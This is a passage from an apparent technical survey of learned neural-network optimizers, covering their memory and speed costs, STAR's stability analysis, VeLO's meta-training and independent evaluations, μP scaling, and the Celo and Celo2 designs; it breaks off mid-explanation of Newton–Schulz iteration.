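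These constants limit the size of the first steps but not their direction. A randomly initialized network is about as likely to move a weight in a direction that increases the loss as in one that decreases it.

### Memory and time

The table shows what each optimizer stores in addition to the weights, and how much memory that takes for a network with 100 million weights at four bytes per number:

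| Optimizer | Numbers stored per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2 | 0.8 GB |
| LSTM (2016) | 80 | 32 GB |
| Hierarchical optimizer (2020) | 10 | 4 GB |
| small_fc_lopt | 4, plus row and column averages | about 1.6 GB |
| VeLO | about 4 | about 1.6 GB |

*Narrowing the Focus* (2024) reports that VeLO, a much larger learned optimizer also from 2022, needs about twice as much memory as Adam, which agrees with the estimate by Metz and colleagues.

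Metz and colleagues found that, on one TPU chip, a training step took 1.13 times as long with small_fc_lopt as with plain gradient descent for ResNet-18, an image classifier, with batches of 128. For a transformer with 43 million weights, the ratio was 1.45 with 16 sequences of 256 characters per batch and 2.39 with two sequences of 512. In both transformer tests, small_fc_lopt added 41 milliseconds per step. As with the hierarchical optimizer of 2017, the relative slowdown shrinks with larger batches.

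Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, timed the 32-unit version on an A100 GPU. The table gives milliseconds for a complete training step, including the gradient. The first column is a vision transformer, and the other two are language models:

| Optimizer | 87 million weights | 356 million | 913 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 61 | 610 | 1,388 |
| Adafactor | 75 | 625 | 1,395 |
| small_fc_lopt, ordinary PyTorch | 813 | 3,462 | out of memory |
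| small_fc_lopt, custom GPU code | 155 | 909 | 2,025 |
| VeLO, ordinary PyTorch | 644 | 2,977 | out of memory |
| VeLO, custom GPU code | 169 | 873 | 1,782 |

Most of the difference between the ordinary and the custom code comes from moving data. The ordinary version writes all 39 inputs for every weight in a tensor to the GPU's main memory, reads them back to normalize them, and does the same with the results of each layer. The custom code calculates the inputs once to find their root mean squares, discards them, and calculates them again when it applies the network, which is faster than storing them.

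The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to speed. *Narrowing the Focus* reports that VeLO's update accounts for 0.92% of the computation in a training step for ResNet-34, compared with 0.019% for Adam. But in the timings for the vision transformer, VeLO's update took about twice as long as computing the gradient, even with the custom code.

Splitting the optimizer step among several GPUs also reduces the slowdown. Normally every GPU repeats the whole step. When Janson and colleagues had each of four GPUs update only its share of a 125-million-weight language model, small_fc_lopt's slowdown relative to Adam fell from 37% to 9%.

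### What the smaller network gives up

Metz and colleagues compared optimizers on two small tasks, training a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and training a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They meta-trained each learned optimizer on the task they tested it on, so the results show what a design can do at its best. They scored each optimizer by its average training loss over 2,000 steps. The strongest hand-designed baseline was NAdamW, a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, using the best of 1,000 random settings for each task.

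The learned optimizers reached lower losses than the hand-designed ones but took more time and memory. No optimizer tested reached a lower loss than small_fc_lopt without taking more time or memory. The same was true of a new LSTM controller that sets Adam's hyperparameters separately for each tensor.

More inputs generally meant lower loss. Combining all the inputs that Metz and colleagues tried gave the best result but required the most computational resources. Factored statistics alone needed very little memory but performed poorly. Adding three momentum averages made them perform as well as input sets that store a full second moment for each weight.

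Network size mattered less. Metz and colleagues tried widths from 2 to 256 units and were surprised that extremely narrow networks could beat tuned NAdamW. Wider networks had lower and more consistent losses, though each increase in width helped less than the one before. Very narrow networks also made meta-training less stable. Shrinking the network below about 64 units didn't save time by itself, because a TPU multiplies matrices in large blocks. Writing out the multiplications as separate operations made the smallest networks nearly twice as fast.

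On both tasks, small_fc_lopt needed fewer steps than NAdamW. It also took less computing time on the convolutional network, but NAdamW took less on the Fashion MNIST network, where the learned optimizer's overhead is larger.

The optimizers transferred poorly to other tasks. Early in meta-training on Fashion MNIST, small_fc_lopt beat the hand-designed baselines on both that task and the CIFAR-10 task. With more meta-training, it kept improving on Fashion MNIST but got worse on CIFAR-10. Tuned settings for NAdamW can overfit in the same way. Longer searches on Fashion MNIST produced settings that did worse on two of four other tasks. For the learned optimizers, transfer depended more on the details of meta-training, including the random seed, than on the architecture.

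### Why a learned rule diverges

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, kept small_fc_lopt's network and inputs but added structure to make it more stable. They began with noisy quadratic losses like those Wu and colleagues used in 2018, where they could calculate exactly when a rule diverges.

In the case of one weight, the loss is ½ax², ignoring the noise. Suppose the rule multiplies the gradient by α + p, where a person sets α and meta-training sets p. Each step gives

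x ← [1 − (α + p)a] · x

The weight approaches the minimum only if the number in square brackets is between −1 and 1, so α + p must be between 0 and 2/a. For a = 4, the range is 0 to 0.5.

An untrained rule has a p close to zero that may have the wrong sign. If p = −0.05 and there is no hand-designed part, x grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step and is 80 million times as large after 100 steps. With a hand-designed part and α = 0.1, the same p multiplies x by 0.8 at every step, so x shrinks. The hand-designed part shifts the safe range for p from (0, 0.5) to (−0.1, 0.4), which puts p = 0, near where meta-training starts, well inside the range instead of at its edge.

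The theorem by Harrison and colleagues extends this to many weights. The learned part becomes a matrix P, and the rule is stable if P's eigenvalues are real and all lie between −α and 2/λ − α, where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Stability also matters for meta-training, because an unstable rule makes the meta-gradients explode on long runs. On a quadratic with two weights and runs of 50 steps, a rule with a well-chosen α became nearly optimal within 1,000 outer updates. With poor choices of α, meta-training could take 100 times as long or fail completely.

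### A descent term, preconditioning and weight decay

Harrison and colleagues called their optimizer STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization". At each step it subtracts

0.001 · g · exp(0.001 · m₁) + 0.001 · (d/s) · exp(0.001 · m₂)

The first part is the descent term, where g is a hand-designed update that combines Adam with momentum at several decay rates. Because g does not pass through the network, it points downhill on average even when the network is untrained. The second part is the learned update, divided by s, a running measure of the size of the weight's gradient. The network outputs d, m₁ and m₂. These changes add only six meta-parameters to the original 197.

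The output m₁ lets the network control the descent term directly. Without m₁, the network could in principle learn an update that cancels the unwanted part of the descent term, but the cancellation would have to be accurate. If the learned update were 10% too small, a tenth of the unwanted part would remain.

Dividing by s is called preconditioning, and Adam does the same when it divides by √v. In the one-weight example, ideal preconditioning divides the update by √a, which changes the upper limit on α + p from 2/a to 2/√a. The limit rises from 0.5 to 1 for a = 4 and from 0.02 to 0.2 for a = 100, so a single learned rule is more likely to be safe on both tasks. The original small_fc_lopt normalized its inputs but not its output. Harrison and colleagues argue that dividing the output is more robust because it also works when the network is untrained. Moudgil and colleagues later normalized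 the whole update in Celo2.

The descent term lowers the upper limit on the learned part, so that part also has to stay small. Harrison and colleagues kept it small by applying strong weight decay to the network's weights during meta-training. Small weights limit the updates even on unfamiliar inputs, whereas penalizing large outputs would have limited them only on inputs that occur in meta-training.

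STAR's memory is stable for a simpler reason. It consists of running averages, which can never exceed the largest value that goes into them.

### Longer runs and unfamiliar tasks

Harrison and colleagues used the same two tasks as Metz and colleagues and again meta-trained on 2,000-step runs. STAR learned faster than small_fc_lopt and reached a lower meta-loss. Past 2,000 steps, small_fc_lopt diverged, while STAR remained stable for nearly 100 times that many steps.

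They then took a version of STAR meta-trained only on the Fashion MNIST network and tried it on 16 other tasks. One was a transformer language model with 175 times as many weights, trained for five times as many steps. The others included a network with normalization layers on CIFAR-10, a small residual network on reduced ImageNet images, and an LSTM language model. On all four, small_fc_lopt diverged, while STAR kept lowering the loss. STAR generally performed about as well as Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, and much better on the CIFAR-10 network.

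STAR needed the right amount of weight decay, which differed between tasks. Picking the better of two versions after seeing the results is a mild form of tuning, though Adam's learning rate was chosen the same way. The four tasks were also selected from the full set. Even so, an optimizer meta-trained on only one small network could train a transformer, which Harrison and colleagues believed nobody had shown before.

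They tested each addition by removing it or changing its strength:

- Without the descent term, meta-training was slower and ended with worse optimizers. The finished optimizers were about equally good on Fashion MNIST but much worse on CIFAR-10.
- Without preconditioning, the meta-loss was generally higher. The effect on longer runs was mixed.
- Weight decay of 0.1 to 0.5 times the outer learning rate worked best. At 1.0 it restricted the optimizer too much. With none, meta-training usually still went well, so the benefit was mainly stability beyond the meta-training horizon.

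The descent term therefore has the strongest support. However, these tests cover two small tasks, and a few bad seeds can dominate an average because an optimizer that becomes unstable usually ends with a very high loss.

### Does the structure leave enough to learn?

One could object that STAR is stable because it is mostly Adam. In the one-weight example, increasing α lowers the largest safe p, and weight decay shrinks the learned part further. If the best rule is very different from Adam, these additions make it harder to find.

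The experiments partly support the objection. Harrison and colleagues also tested the descent term with its learned magnitude but without the learned update, so the network only adjusted the step size of a hand-designed optimizer. Neither this version nor STAR was consistently better on the unfamiliar tasks. STAR performed clearly better on some tasks, so the learned update can help, but much of the improvement over small_fc_lopt evidently comes from the hand-designed part.

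Harrison and colleagues were unsure that a bias towards descent is right for neural networks. Always going downhill leads to the best solution on a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, and accepting a higher loss for a while can help, as the earlier example of short-horizon bias showed. STAR can reduce its descent term through m₁, but with a constant of 0.001, m₁ would have to fall to about −693 to halve that term.

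The argument for the structure is that a more flexible rule is no help if it diverges. The original small_fc_lopt could represent more unusual updates, but it was almost always less stable than either STAR or the controller on the unfamiliar tasks. Meta-training on a single task also provides little evidence for learning a general rule, so it makes sense to build in what people already know about optimization.

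Changing the meta-training can have a similar effect without a permanent descent term. In 2026, Huang and colleagues used the 32-unit small_fc_lopt to train a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The transformer reached 32% accuracy, compared with 74% for AdamW. After they meta-trained the same optimizer network by a new method, the transformer reached 75%. In the new method, the network began by imitating a hand-designed optimizer, and meta-training spent more time on the later parts of runs. Much of the help again came from a hand-designed optimizer, but the imitation ended before meta-training did, so the network could learn to behave differently from the optimizer it had imitated.

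## 2022–2023: VeLO and the tests of its generality

The small feedforward optimizers of 2022 could beat tuned NAdamW on their own meta-training task but transferred poorly to others. Later that year, Metz and colleagues released VeLO (short for versatile learned optimizer), which they intended to train any kind of deep network without tuning. It uses the same tiny network for each weight, along with a much larger one that reconfigures the tiny network for every tensor (a weight matrix or bias vector). Its meta-training used about 100 times as much compute and 1,000 times as many tasks as that of the 2020 optimizer.

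### A network that produces another network

A network with four units per layer can represent one good update rule, but hardly a range of rules for different situations. In the 2020 design, each tensor's LSTM sent 17 extra inputs to the small networks. Those networks all shared the same weights, so they had to be large enough to handle the extra inputs in every situation, and the compute they needed grew in proportion to the number of weights in the optimizee.

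VeLO's LSTM instead produces the weights of the small network, which makes it a hypernetwork. The small network then only has to carry out one rule at a time. The LSTM can have 512 units because it runs once per tensor, not once per weight. It receives:

- the fraction of the run that is complete
- signals for whether the loss is falling (about −1), flat (0) or rising (1), over several time scales
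- statistics of the tensor's running gradient averages
- the tensor's number of dimensions, which separates biases from matrices

VeLO encodes training progress as tanh(10(t/T − s)) for nine values of s between 0.03 and 1.1, where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. Halfway through a run, the input is 0.76 for s = 0.4 and −0.76 for s = 0.6. Because these inputs depend on T, the user has to choose it before training starts.

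One step of VeLO goes as follows:

1. Backpropagation supplies the gradients, and VeLO updates its running averages of the gradients and the loss.
2. VeLO calculates the LSTM inputs for each tensor. It also mixes in the largest values of some learned features across all tensors, so each LSTM has some information about the rest of the optimizee.
3. Each LSTM outputs a number c, which adjusts the step size, and a list of mixing coefficients.
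4. VeLO has a bank of small networks with meta-trained weights. It multiplies each network's weights by the matching coefficient, adds them up and multiplies the result by 100. This gives the small network for that tensor at that step.
5. For every weight in the tensor, the small network turns the usual normalized inputs into a direction d. The update is 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · c) · ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the tensor's squared weights.

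(The small network also outputs a magnitude, as before. Metz and colleagues write that it enters the update, but their printed formula leaves it out.)

Suppose the bank holds three networks, whose values for one connection are 0.002, −0.001 and 0.004. With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 0.25, the weighted sum is 0.001, which is multiplied by 100 to give the connection a weight of 0.1. If the coefficients change to 1, 0 and 0, the weight becomes 0.2. Now take a 20×20 matrix whose weights are typically about 0.5 in size, so ‖p‖ is about 10. With d = 0.5 and c = 100, the update is about 0.0055, or about 1% of a typical weight. If all the weights were twice as large, the update would double.

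Metz and colleagues found that VeLO had learned to raise its step sizes early in a training run and lower them at the end. Step sizes also differed between tensors by up to a factor of a million, far more than in any hand-designed optimizer they examined. In another experiment, they gave VeLO the validation loss as input instead of the training loss. It took smaller steps once the network began to overfit, although meta-training had not involved validation data.

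### Meta-training on generated tasks

A program generated the tasks, as it had in 2020. They included training convolutional networks, image generators, transformers, and other learned optimizers. The program also modified many tasks to make them behave differently in training. It could rescale the weights by factors of up to 1,000, reduce the numerical precision, or apply each gradient several steps late.

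The run times of these tasks varied by up to four orders of magnitude, and measuring them was slow because compiling a task could take minutes. Metz and colleagues timed about 10,000 tasks and trained networks to predict the run time from a task's description, so the program could reject slow tasks within milliseconds. Rejecting them kept the compute needed for meta-training manageable but restricted the tasks mostly to very small networks.

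The meta-loss was the training loss at the end of the run. Progress in the middle of a run does not count toward this objective, and VeLO's loss often falls steeply just before the end. To estimate the meta-gradient, the researchers used ordinary evolution strategies with pairs of complete runs. They did not use Persistent Evolution Strategies, which would have allowed updates to VeLO during a run, because complete runs were simpler, needed less communication between machines, and made it easy to target the final loss.

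They also rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length 1 before averaging, so that tasks with large losses could not dominate the average. This worked better than rescaling the losses by hand, but it can reverse the direction of a noisy meta-gradient. If the estimates for one meta-parameter are +12 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, their average is +0.3. After rescaling, the estimates are +1 and −1, and the average is −0.8.

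Meta-training had four phases, and the team changed the settings by hand as problems appeared:

1. For about 17 days, VeLO trained the smallest networks in runs of 200 to 20,000 steps.
2. When test results showed that VeLO was overfitting to these tasks, the team switched to medium-sized ones.
3. VeLO then began to diverge on some test tasks, so the team returned to an earlier version and doubled the number of tasks per outer update.
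4. VeLO still did poorly on long runs, so the team raised the maximum length to 200,000 steps and added larger tasks.

Metz and colleagues describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they could train only one model at full scale. Training took about a month on up to 4,000 TPUs, mostly idle chips in Google data centres around the world. The chips' matrix units ran at less than 10% of capacity because the tasks were small. Moudgil and colleagues put the total at about ten times the compute used for the language model GPT-3. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) argue that needing this much compute makes it impractical to improve on VeLO in the same way.

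### The VeLOdrome benchmark

VeLOdrome, the team's own benchmark, has 83 main tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They resemble the meta-training tasks but have more conventional designs. VeLO ran once per task, for 10,000 steps. The baselines included 15 hand-designed optimizers with about 15 learning rates each, and NAdamW with 1,000 combinations of settings such as learning-rate warm-up and decay.

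An optimizer's score is its speed-up over Adam with the best constant learning rate. If Adam needs 40,000 steps to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches in 10,000, the speed-up is 4. VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also beat the best of the 1,000 NAdamW runs on over 85% of tasks.

This score favours any optimizer that reduces its step size towards the end. With a constant learning rate, gradient noise stops the loss from falling below a certain level, so Adam may need far longer to match a run that ended with small steps. Metz and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a stronger baseline, the best of Adam with and without learning-rate decay and RAdam, a variant of Adam. The table covers an extended set of 109 tasks:

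| Optimizer | Runs per task | Median speed-up over Adam | Median over stronger baseline | 5th percentile over stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 0.02 |
| Learned optimizer of 2020 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| First 10 settings on the TaskSet list | 10 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Best version of Shampoo | 90 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| NAdamW | 1,000 | 2.70 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

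(Shampoo is a hand-designed optimizer that uses relationships between the gradients within a matrix.)

With a single run, VeLO has the highest median in both comparisons, but the last column shows that it did very badly on a few tasks. A speed-up of 0.02 means the baseline reached the same loss in a fiftieth of the steps. The weak results came mainly from tasks where VeLO trained other learned optimizers or used gradients estimated by evolution strategies. These failures matter a great deal to someone who has to finish every task. If training times are averaged instead of speed-ups, with each capped at ten times Adam's, VeLO takes 1.02 times as long as Adam.

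### Larger networks and the failures VeLO's team reported

Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with 20 random settings of Adam, all with warm-up and decay, on six larger training problems, called workloads, from a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. VeLO matched or beat the best Adam setting's training loss on five. On the sixth, a graph network that predicts molecular properties, it ranked near the middle of the 20. The image classifier ResNet-50 did substantially worse on new data when trained with VeLO than with Adam. When the team tried 100 settings of Adam instead of 20, Adam also overtook VeLO on the translation workload.

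VeLO did well on several other problems unlike its meta-training tasks, including object detection and a 200-million-weight transformer that plays Atari games. Its clearest success was in training a graph network to predict the energies of crystals, where it reached a lower training loss in 46,000 steps than tuned Adam did in 184,000. But the network trained with VeLO had a higher error on new crystals than the one trained with Adam until the researchers limited the size of the gradients that VeLO received.

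VeLO fell behind other optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. It matched or beat Adam, whose settings people had refined for over a year, on vision transformers of the smaller "B" size, but not on those with 300 million and 650 million weights. A 100-million-weight language model often diverged until the team added weight decay, which introduced a setting to tune. With 8 billion weights, VeLO was unstable even with weight decay, and did worse than an untuned Adafactor that used a quarter of the batch size. Few of VeLO's meta-training tasks had used models with more than about 25 million weights.

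VeLO was also unreliable in long runs. On the crystal problem, it beat Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 steps it reached a worse loss than in shorter runs. The team worked around this by averaging the gradients of several steps before each update, which keeps the number of updates below 150,000.

VeLO also handled partly trained networks badly, because all its meta-training runs had started from random weights. When it took over from Adam, the loss immediately jumped, which is a serious drawback for fine-tuning. Extending one of VeLO's own runs worked best if the user kept its stored averages and raised the total step count, but a single run planned at full length from the start was usually slightly better.

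In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned to walk but earned much less reward than one trained with default Adam. When the gradients came from evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand still. VeLO could meta-train an optimizer of the simpler 2020 design, but it failed to meta-train a new copy of itself, diverging after about 500 outer updates.

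### An independent evaluation

Meta-training VeLO is worthwhile only if it saves more compute on new tasks than the meta-training used. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* on four MLCommons workloads: ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a network for molecular data, one for MRI scans, and one that predicts clicks on advertisements. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, each with one default setting. The three Adam variants used learning-rate warm-up and decay, while the two momentum methods used constant learning rates.

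They first compared the losses after a fixed number of steps:

| Workload | Training: VeLO | Training: best other | Validation: VeLO | Validation: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| MRI | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| ImageNet | 0.105 | 0.047 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

VeLO won one training comparison and one validation comparison, on different workloads. The "best other" column is a demanding standard because it shows the best of five optimizers, chosen after the fact. But VeLO also had a higher training loss than Adam on three of the four workloads.

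To compare speed, Rezk and colleagues set each workload's target at the best median result that any optimizer had achieved after 75% of the allowed time or steps. Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, while VeLO reached only the one for molecules, taking 1.4 times as long as Adam to do so.

VeLO reached three validation targets within the time limit, compared with two for NAdamW and one for Adam. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely, partly because its steps were slower and it completed fewer of them. Slower steps can't be the whole explanation, because VeLO was the only optimizer to reach all four validation targets when they limited steps instead of time. But some margins were tiny, with Adam missing the timed target on the MRI workload by less than 0.06 percentage points.

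Third, they tested the claim that VeLO needs no tuning by setting its total step count to either 100% or 75% of the steps that fit in the time limit. VeLO reached the training target for molecules only with 100%, and the one for advertisements only with 75%. They concluded that the step count is a critical hyperparameter.

Metz and colleagues had also called the step count VeLO's one hyperparameter, so the disagreement is partly about wording. Adam's learning-rate decay needs a step count too, and Rezk and colleagues set it to 75% of the expected steps. This suited the benchmark, whose targets were taken from the 75% mark, while VeLO at the 100% setting makes much of its progress near the end. The difference may explain some of Adam's advantage in speed, but not its lower final training losses.

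### Why the two evaluations disagree

Only ResNet-50 and the molecule network appear in both sets of MLCommons tests, and the results are reversed on both:

| Workload and loss | Metz and colleagues | Rezk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, training | VeLO level with the best of 20 Adam runs | VeLO's loss more than twice that of default Adam |
| ResNet-50, validation | VeLO clearly worse than Adam | VeLO better than all five default optimizers |
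| Molecules, training | VeLO around the middle of the 20 Adam runs | VeLO better than all five default optimizers |

Tuning explains the ResNet-50 results. In the evaluation by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the best default optimizer and 77.4% for a reference run with tuned settings. VeLO thus did better than an untuned optimizer but worse than a well-tuned one, which is consistent with both papers.

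It does not explain why default Adam reached a lower training loss than VeLO when the best of 20 settings in the earlier search had only tied with VeLO. Rezk and colleagues think their learning-rate schedule may have been better than any the earlier search found. Weight decay is another possible reason, because it often raises training loss while improving results on new data. Every Adam run in the earlier search used a weight decay of at least 0.01, while the Adam runs by Rezk and colleagues used none.

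The tasks probably explain most of the gap between VeLO's fourfold speed-up on VeLOdrome and its lack of any training speed-up on MLCommons. VeLOdrome's tasks are small and similar to those in meta-training, and the fourfold figure is measured against Adam without learning-rate decay. Metz and colleagues had warned that the right choice of tasks could make any optimizer look strongest. That caution also applies to the later MLCommons evaluation, which gives good reason to doubt that VeLO speeds up training in general, but its four workloads are too few to show that Adam is usually better.

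### Retests up to 2026

Later comparisons confirmed the limits that VeLO's own team had reported. Moudgil and colleagues, who tested VeLO against their Celo2, which needs much less compute, write that VeLO failed to generalize to models with more than 600 million weights. VeLO was competitive on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but not on one with 1.3 billion. On three Atari games, its scores plateaued far below those of tuned AdamW. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included small vision transformers and downsized ImageNet images.

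VeLO remained hard to beat on small networks. In a 2026 comparison by Choi and colleagues on 12 small tasks, it improved on default Adam by an average of 4.5%. It came slightly behind their own optimizer but ahead of every hand-designed one, even when those were tuned separately for each task. VeLO had the lowest loss on a 7-million-weight language model and the highest accuracy, 35.2%, on the CIFAR-100 vision transformer. It also beat default Adam on all nine graph networks, which its meta-training had not included as a model type.

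VeLO's slower steps offset some of this advantage. On the small language model, the optimizer of Choi and colleagues finished training first, with a lower loss than VeLO had at that point. VeLO reached a lower loss only with additional computing time.

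## 2023–2026: learned optimizers trained in hours and applied to language models

Few groups could afford to improve on VeLO by scaling up its meta-training. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, instead kept the meta-training tasks tiny and changed the update rule so that it would work on much larger networks. By 2026, their optimizers needed only a few GPU-hours of meta-training and could train language models with over a billion weights.

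An early sign that this could work came from distributed training, in which several machines each train a copy of the network for a few steps and then combine their results. In *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning*, a learned optimizer computes the combined update. One version trained the image classifier ResNet-50, which has 50 times as many weights as the network used in meta-training. Two versions beat the hand-designed methods for this kind of distributed training by a large margin on a small vision transformer.

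### Carrying a rule to wider networks

Learned optimizers often fail on networks that are wider, with more units per layer, than those used in meta-training. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs multiplied by their weights. Many of these terms cancel at first because the initial weights are random, but the changes from an update mostly push the sum in the same direction, so the total change grows with width. If the inputs are all about 1 in size and an update moves every weight by 0.001, the sum changes by 0.128 in a layer of width 128 but by 8.2 in a layer of width 8,192, so a step that suits the narrow network can ruin the wide one.

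Greg Yang and colleagues introduced the maximal update parametrization, or μP, in 2021, and it corrects for this. A parametrization, in the definition that *u-μP* (2024) quotes, is a rule for changing hyperparameters when the width changes. Under the standard parametrization, parts of a network become unstable or stop learning as it gets wider. μP keeps every layer learning and ideally leaves the best hyperparameters unchanged. Developers of language models use it to avoid expensive tuning. In an example from *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters carried over to one with 6.7 billion.

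Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *μLO*, worked out the corresponding rules for two learned optimizers, VeLO and small_fc_lopt (the small feedforward network of 2022):

- Weights in the input and hidden layers start with a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to the layer.
- Weights in the output layer start with a variance of 1, and the network divides that layer's results by its number of inputs.
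- The optimizer divides its updates to hidden layers by the number of inputs and leaves other updates unchanged.

The last rule solves the problem in the example. Because small_fc_lopt normalizes its inputs, its raw updates are about the same size at any width. Dividing them by the width keeps the change in each unit's sum about the same too.

The team meta-trained its optimizers in runs of 1,000 steps on networks of width 128, 512 and 1,024 that classify small ImageNet images. Meta-training small_fc_lopt took 100 GPU-hours. Meta-training at width 128 alone gave worse results on wide networks and long runs. Under the standard parametrization, small_fc_lopt with the same meta-training diverged on networks wider than 2,048, while the μP version trained networks of width 8,192 smoothly.

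Thérien and colleagues ranked six optimizers by training loss on five kinds of task, including a vision transformer and a language model. The table gives the average ranks for the widest networks after 5,000 steps, where 1 is best:

| Optimizer | Average rank |
|---|---|
| small_fc_lopt with μP | 1.6 |
| VeLO design with μP | 2.0 |
| Adam with μP | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 3.8 |
| small_fc_lopt, standard parametrization | 5.2 |
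| VeLO design, standard parametrization | 5.8 |

The two VeLO entries are new optimizers with VeLO's architecture, meta-trained on the same few tasks. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Thérien and colleagues also compared their optimizers with the original VeLO. Their optimizers often matched or beat it on wide networks.

The comparison with AdamW overstates the learned optimizer's advantage. The researchers tried more than 500 settings per task, but only at width 1,024, and did not retune AdamW for wider networks, even though the best learning rate usually changes with width under the standard parametrization. Adam with μP is a fairer baseline, and it came much closer to the learned optimizer.

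The μP versions also did better on deeper networks (16 layers instead of 3) and in longer runs (25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training length). The theory covers only width, so it does not predict these benefits. Thérien and colleagues suspect that μP helps by keeping the signals inside the network stable. They leave open whether μP is the best parametrization for learned optimizers, since Everett and colleagues had found in 2024 that the standard parametrization could outperform it if each layer had its own learning rate.

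### Celo: separate training for the rule and the schedule

In 2025, Moudgil and colleagues introduced Celo, short for compute-efficient learned optimizer. It separates the choice of update from the choice of overall step size. A small feedforward network computes an update for every weight, much as in small_fc_lopt. An LSTM with 64 units, the scheduler, then multiplies all the updates by a single number:

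ηₜ = α · exp(oₜ)

Here oₜ is the LSTM's output and α is a constant. VeLO's LSTM receives statistics about each tensor, and these can look very different on a new task. Celo's scheduler receives only the run's progress and the normalized loss, which look similar for small and large networks.

Meta-training used four image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), all shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The optimizee had one hidden layer of 32 units and only about 6,500 weights, even with colour images. Moudgil and colleagues first meta-trained the update rule, then froze it and meta-trained the scheduler, all within 24 hours on one GPU.

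To get more variety from four tasks, they used task augmentation, a version of RNNprop's random scaling that applies a single random factor, between 0.001 and 1,000, to the whole network.

The researchers tested Celo on 17 new tasks for 2,000 steps each. They divided the final loss of the best Adam run by the final loss of the optimizer under test, then averaged the middle half of these scores so that a few extreme results could not dominate. A score above 1 is better than tuned Adam. Removing or replacing parts of Celo gave the following scores:

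| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Celo | 1.20 |
| No task augmentation | 1.07 |
| Adam's formula with a learned scheduler | 1.06 |
| Learned update rule without a scheduler | 0.99 |
| Rule and scheduler trained together | 0.89 |

A score of 1.20 corresponds to a loss about 17% lower than Adam's. The learned rule and the learned schedule both contributed, but only when Moudgil and colleagues trained them one after the other. The rule and schedule quickly overfitted to the four tasks when trained together.

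Celo also beat the other learned optimizers, which were all meta-trained on the same four tasks with the same budget. One of these was a smaller version of VeLO, so the result shows that Celo makes better use of a day of meta-training but doesn't show that it beats the original VeLO. No test run was longer than the longest meta-training run. Moudgil and colleagues later wrote that Celo fell short of VeLO on large tasks and blamed the learned scheduler.

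Around the same time, the PyLO library made learned optimizers easier to try. The main code for small_fc_lopt, VeLO and Celo runs in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, while many practitioners use PyTorch. With PyLO, they can run small_fc_lopt and VeLO like any other PyTorch optimizer.

### Celo2 leaves the step size to the user

Celo2, from February 2026, has no learned scheduler. The user chooses the learning rate and schedule, as with AdamW, and meta-training focuses on the update rule. Moudgil and colleagues therefore removed the inputs that encode the step number. The network has two hidden layers of eight units and one output per weight, which gives the direction of the update without a separate magnitude.

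Celo2 then divides this output by its root mean square over the tensor, as small_fc_lopt already did with its inputs. With a learning rate of 0.0002, a typical weight therefore moves by about 0.0002 per step, however large the network's outputs are. In small_fc_lopt, an unusual input could still produce a huge step.

Normalization also keeps Celo2's steps the same size, even near a minimum, until the user's schedule lowers the learning rate. Plain gradient descent slows down near a minimum because the gradients get smaller.

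The full version of Celo2 adds two techniques from hand-designed optimizers. It orthogonalizes the update for each weight matrix, and it uses AdamW for biases and other one-dimensional parameters. In language models, AdamW also updates the embeddings, the table that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. Based on the dimensions Moudgil and colleagues give, the embeddings make up about 64% of their 30-million-weight model, 31% of the 124-million-weight model and 8% of the 1.3-billion-weight model.

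### Orthogonalization with a 2×2 matrix

Orthogonalization comes from Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon keeps a momentum matrix for each weight matrix and orthogonalizes it before taking a step. Suppose the momentum is

M = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Multiplying M by the input (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so M stretches this input by a factor of 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), a factor of 1. Every possible input is a mixture of these two. A step in proportion to M would thus change the layer's response to the sum of its inputs nine times as much as its response to their difference.

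Orthogonalization keeps the directions and sets both factors to 1. In this example, the result is

[[1, 0], [0, 1]]

which changes the two responses equally. Adam does something quite different because it treats each entry separately. On its first step, it keeps only the sign of each gradient, so a gradient of M gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. This matrix doubles (1, 1) and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the step does nothing to the layer's response to the difference. By strengthening such weak directions, orthogonalization lets a network learn from patterns that contribute little to the gradient.

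The stretching factors are known as singular values, and calculating them exactly is slow. Muon and Celo2 use Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then applies this formula five times:

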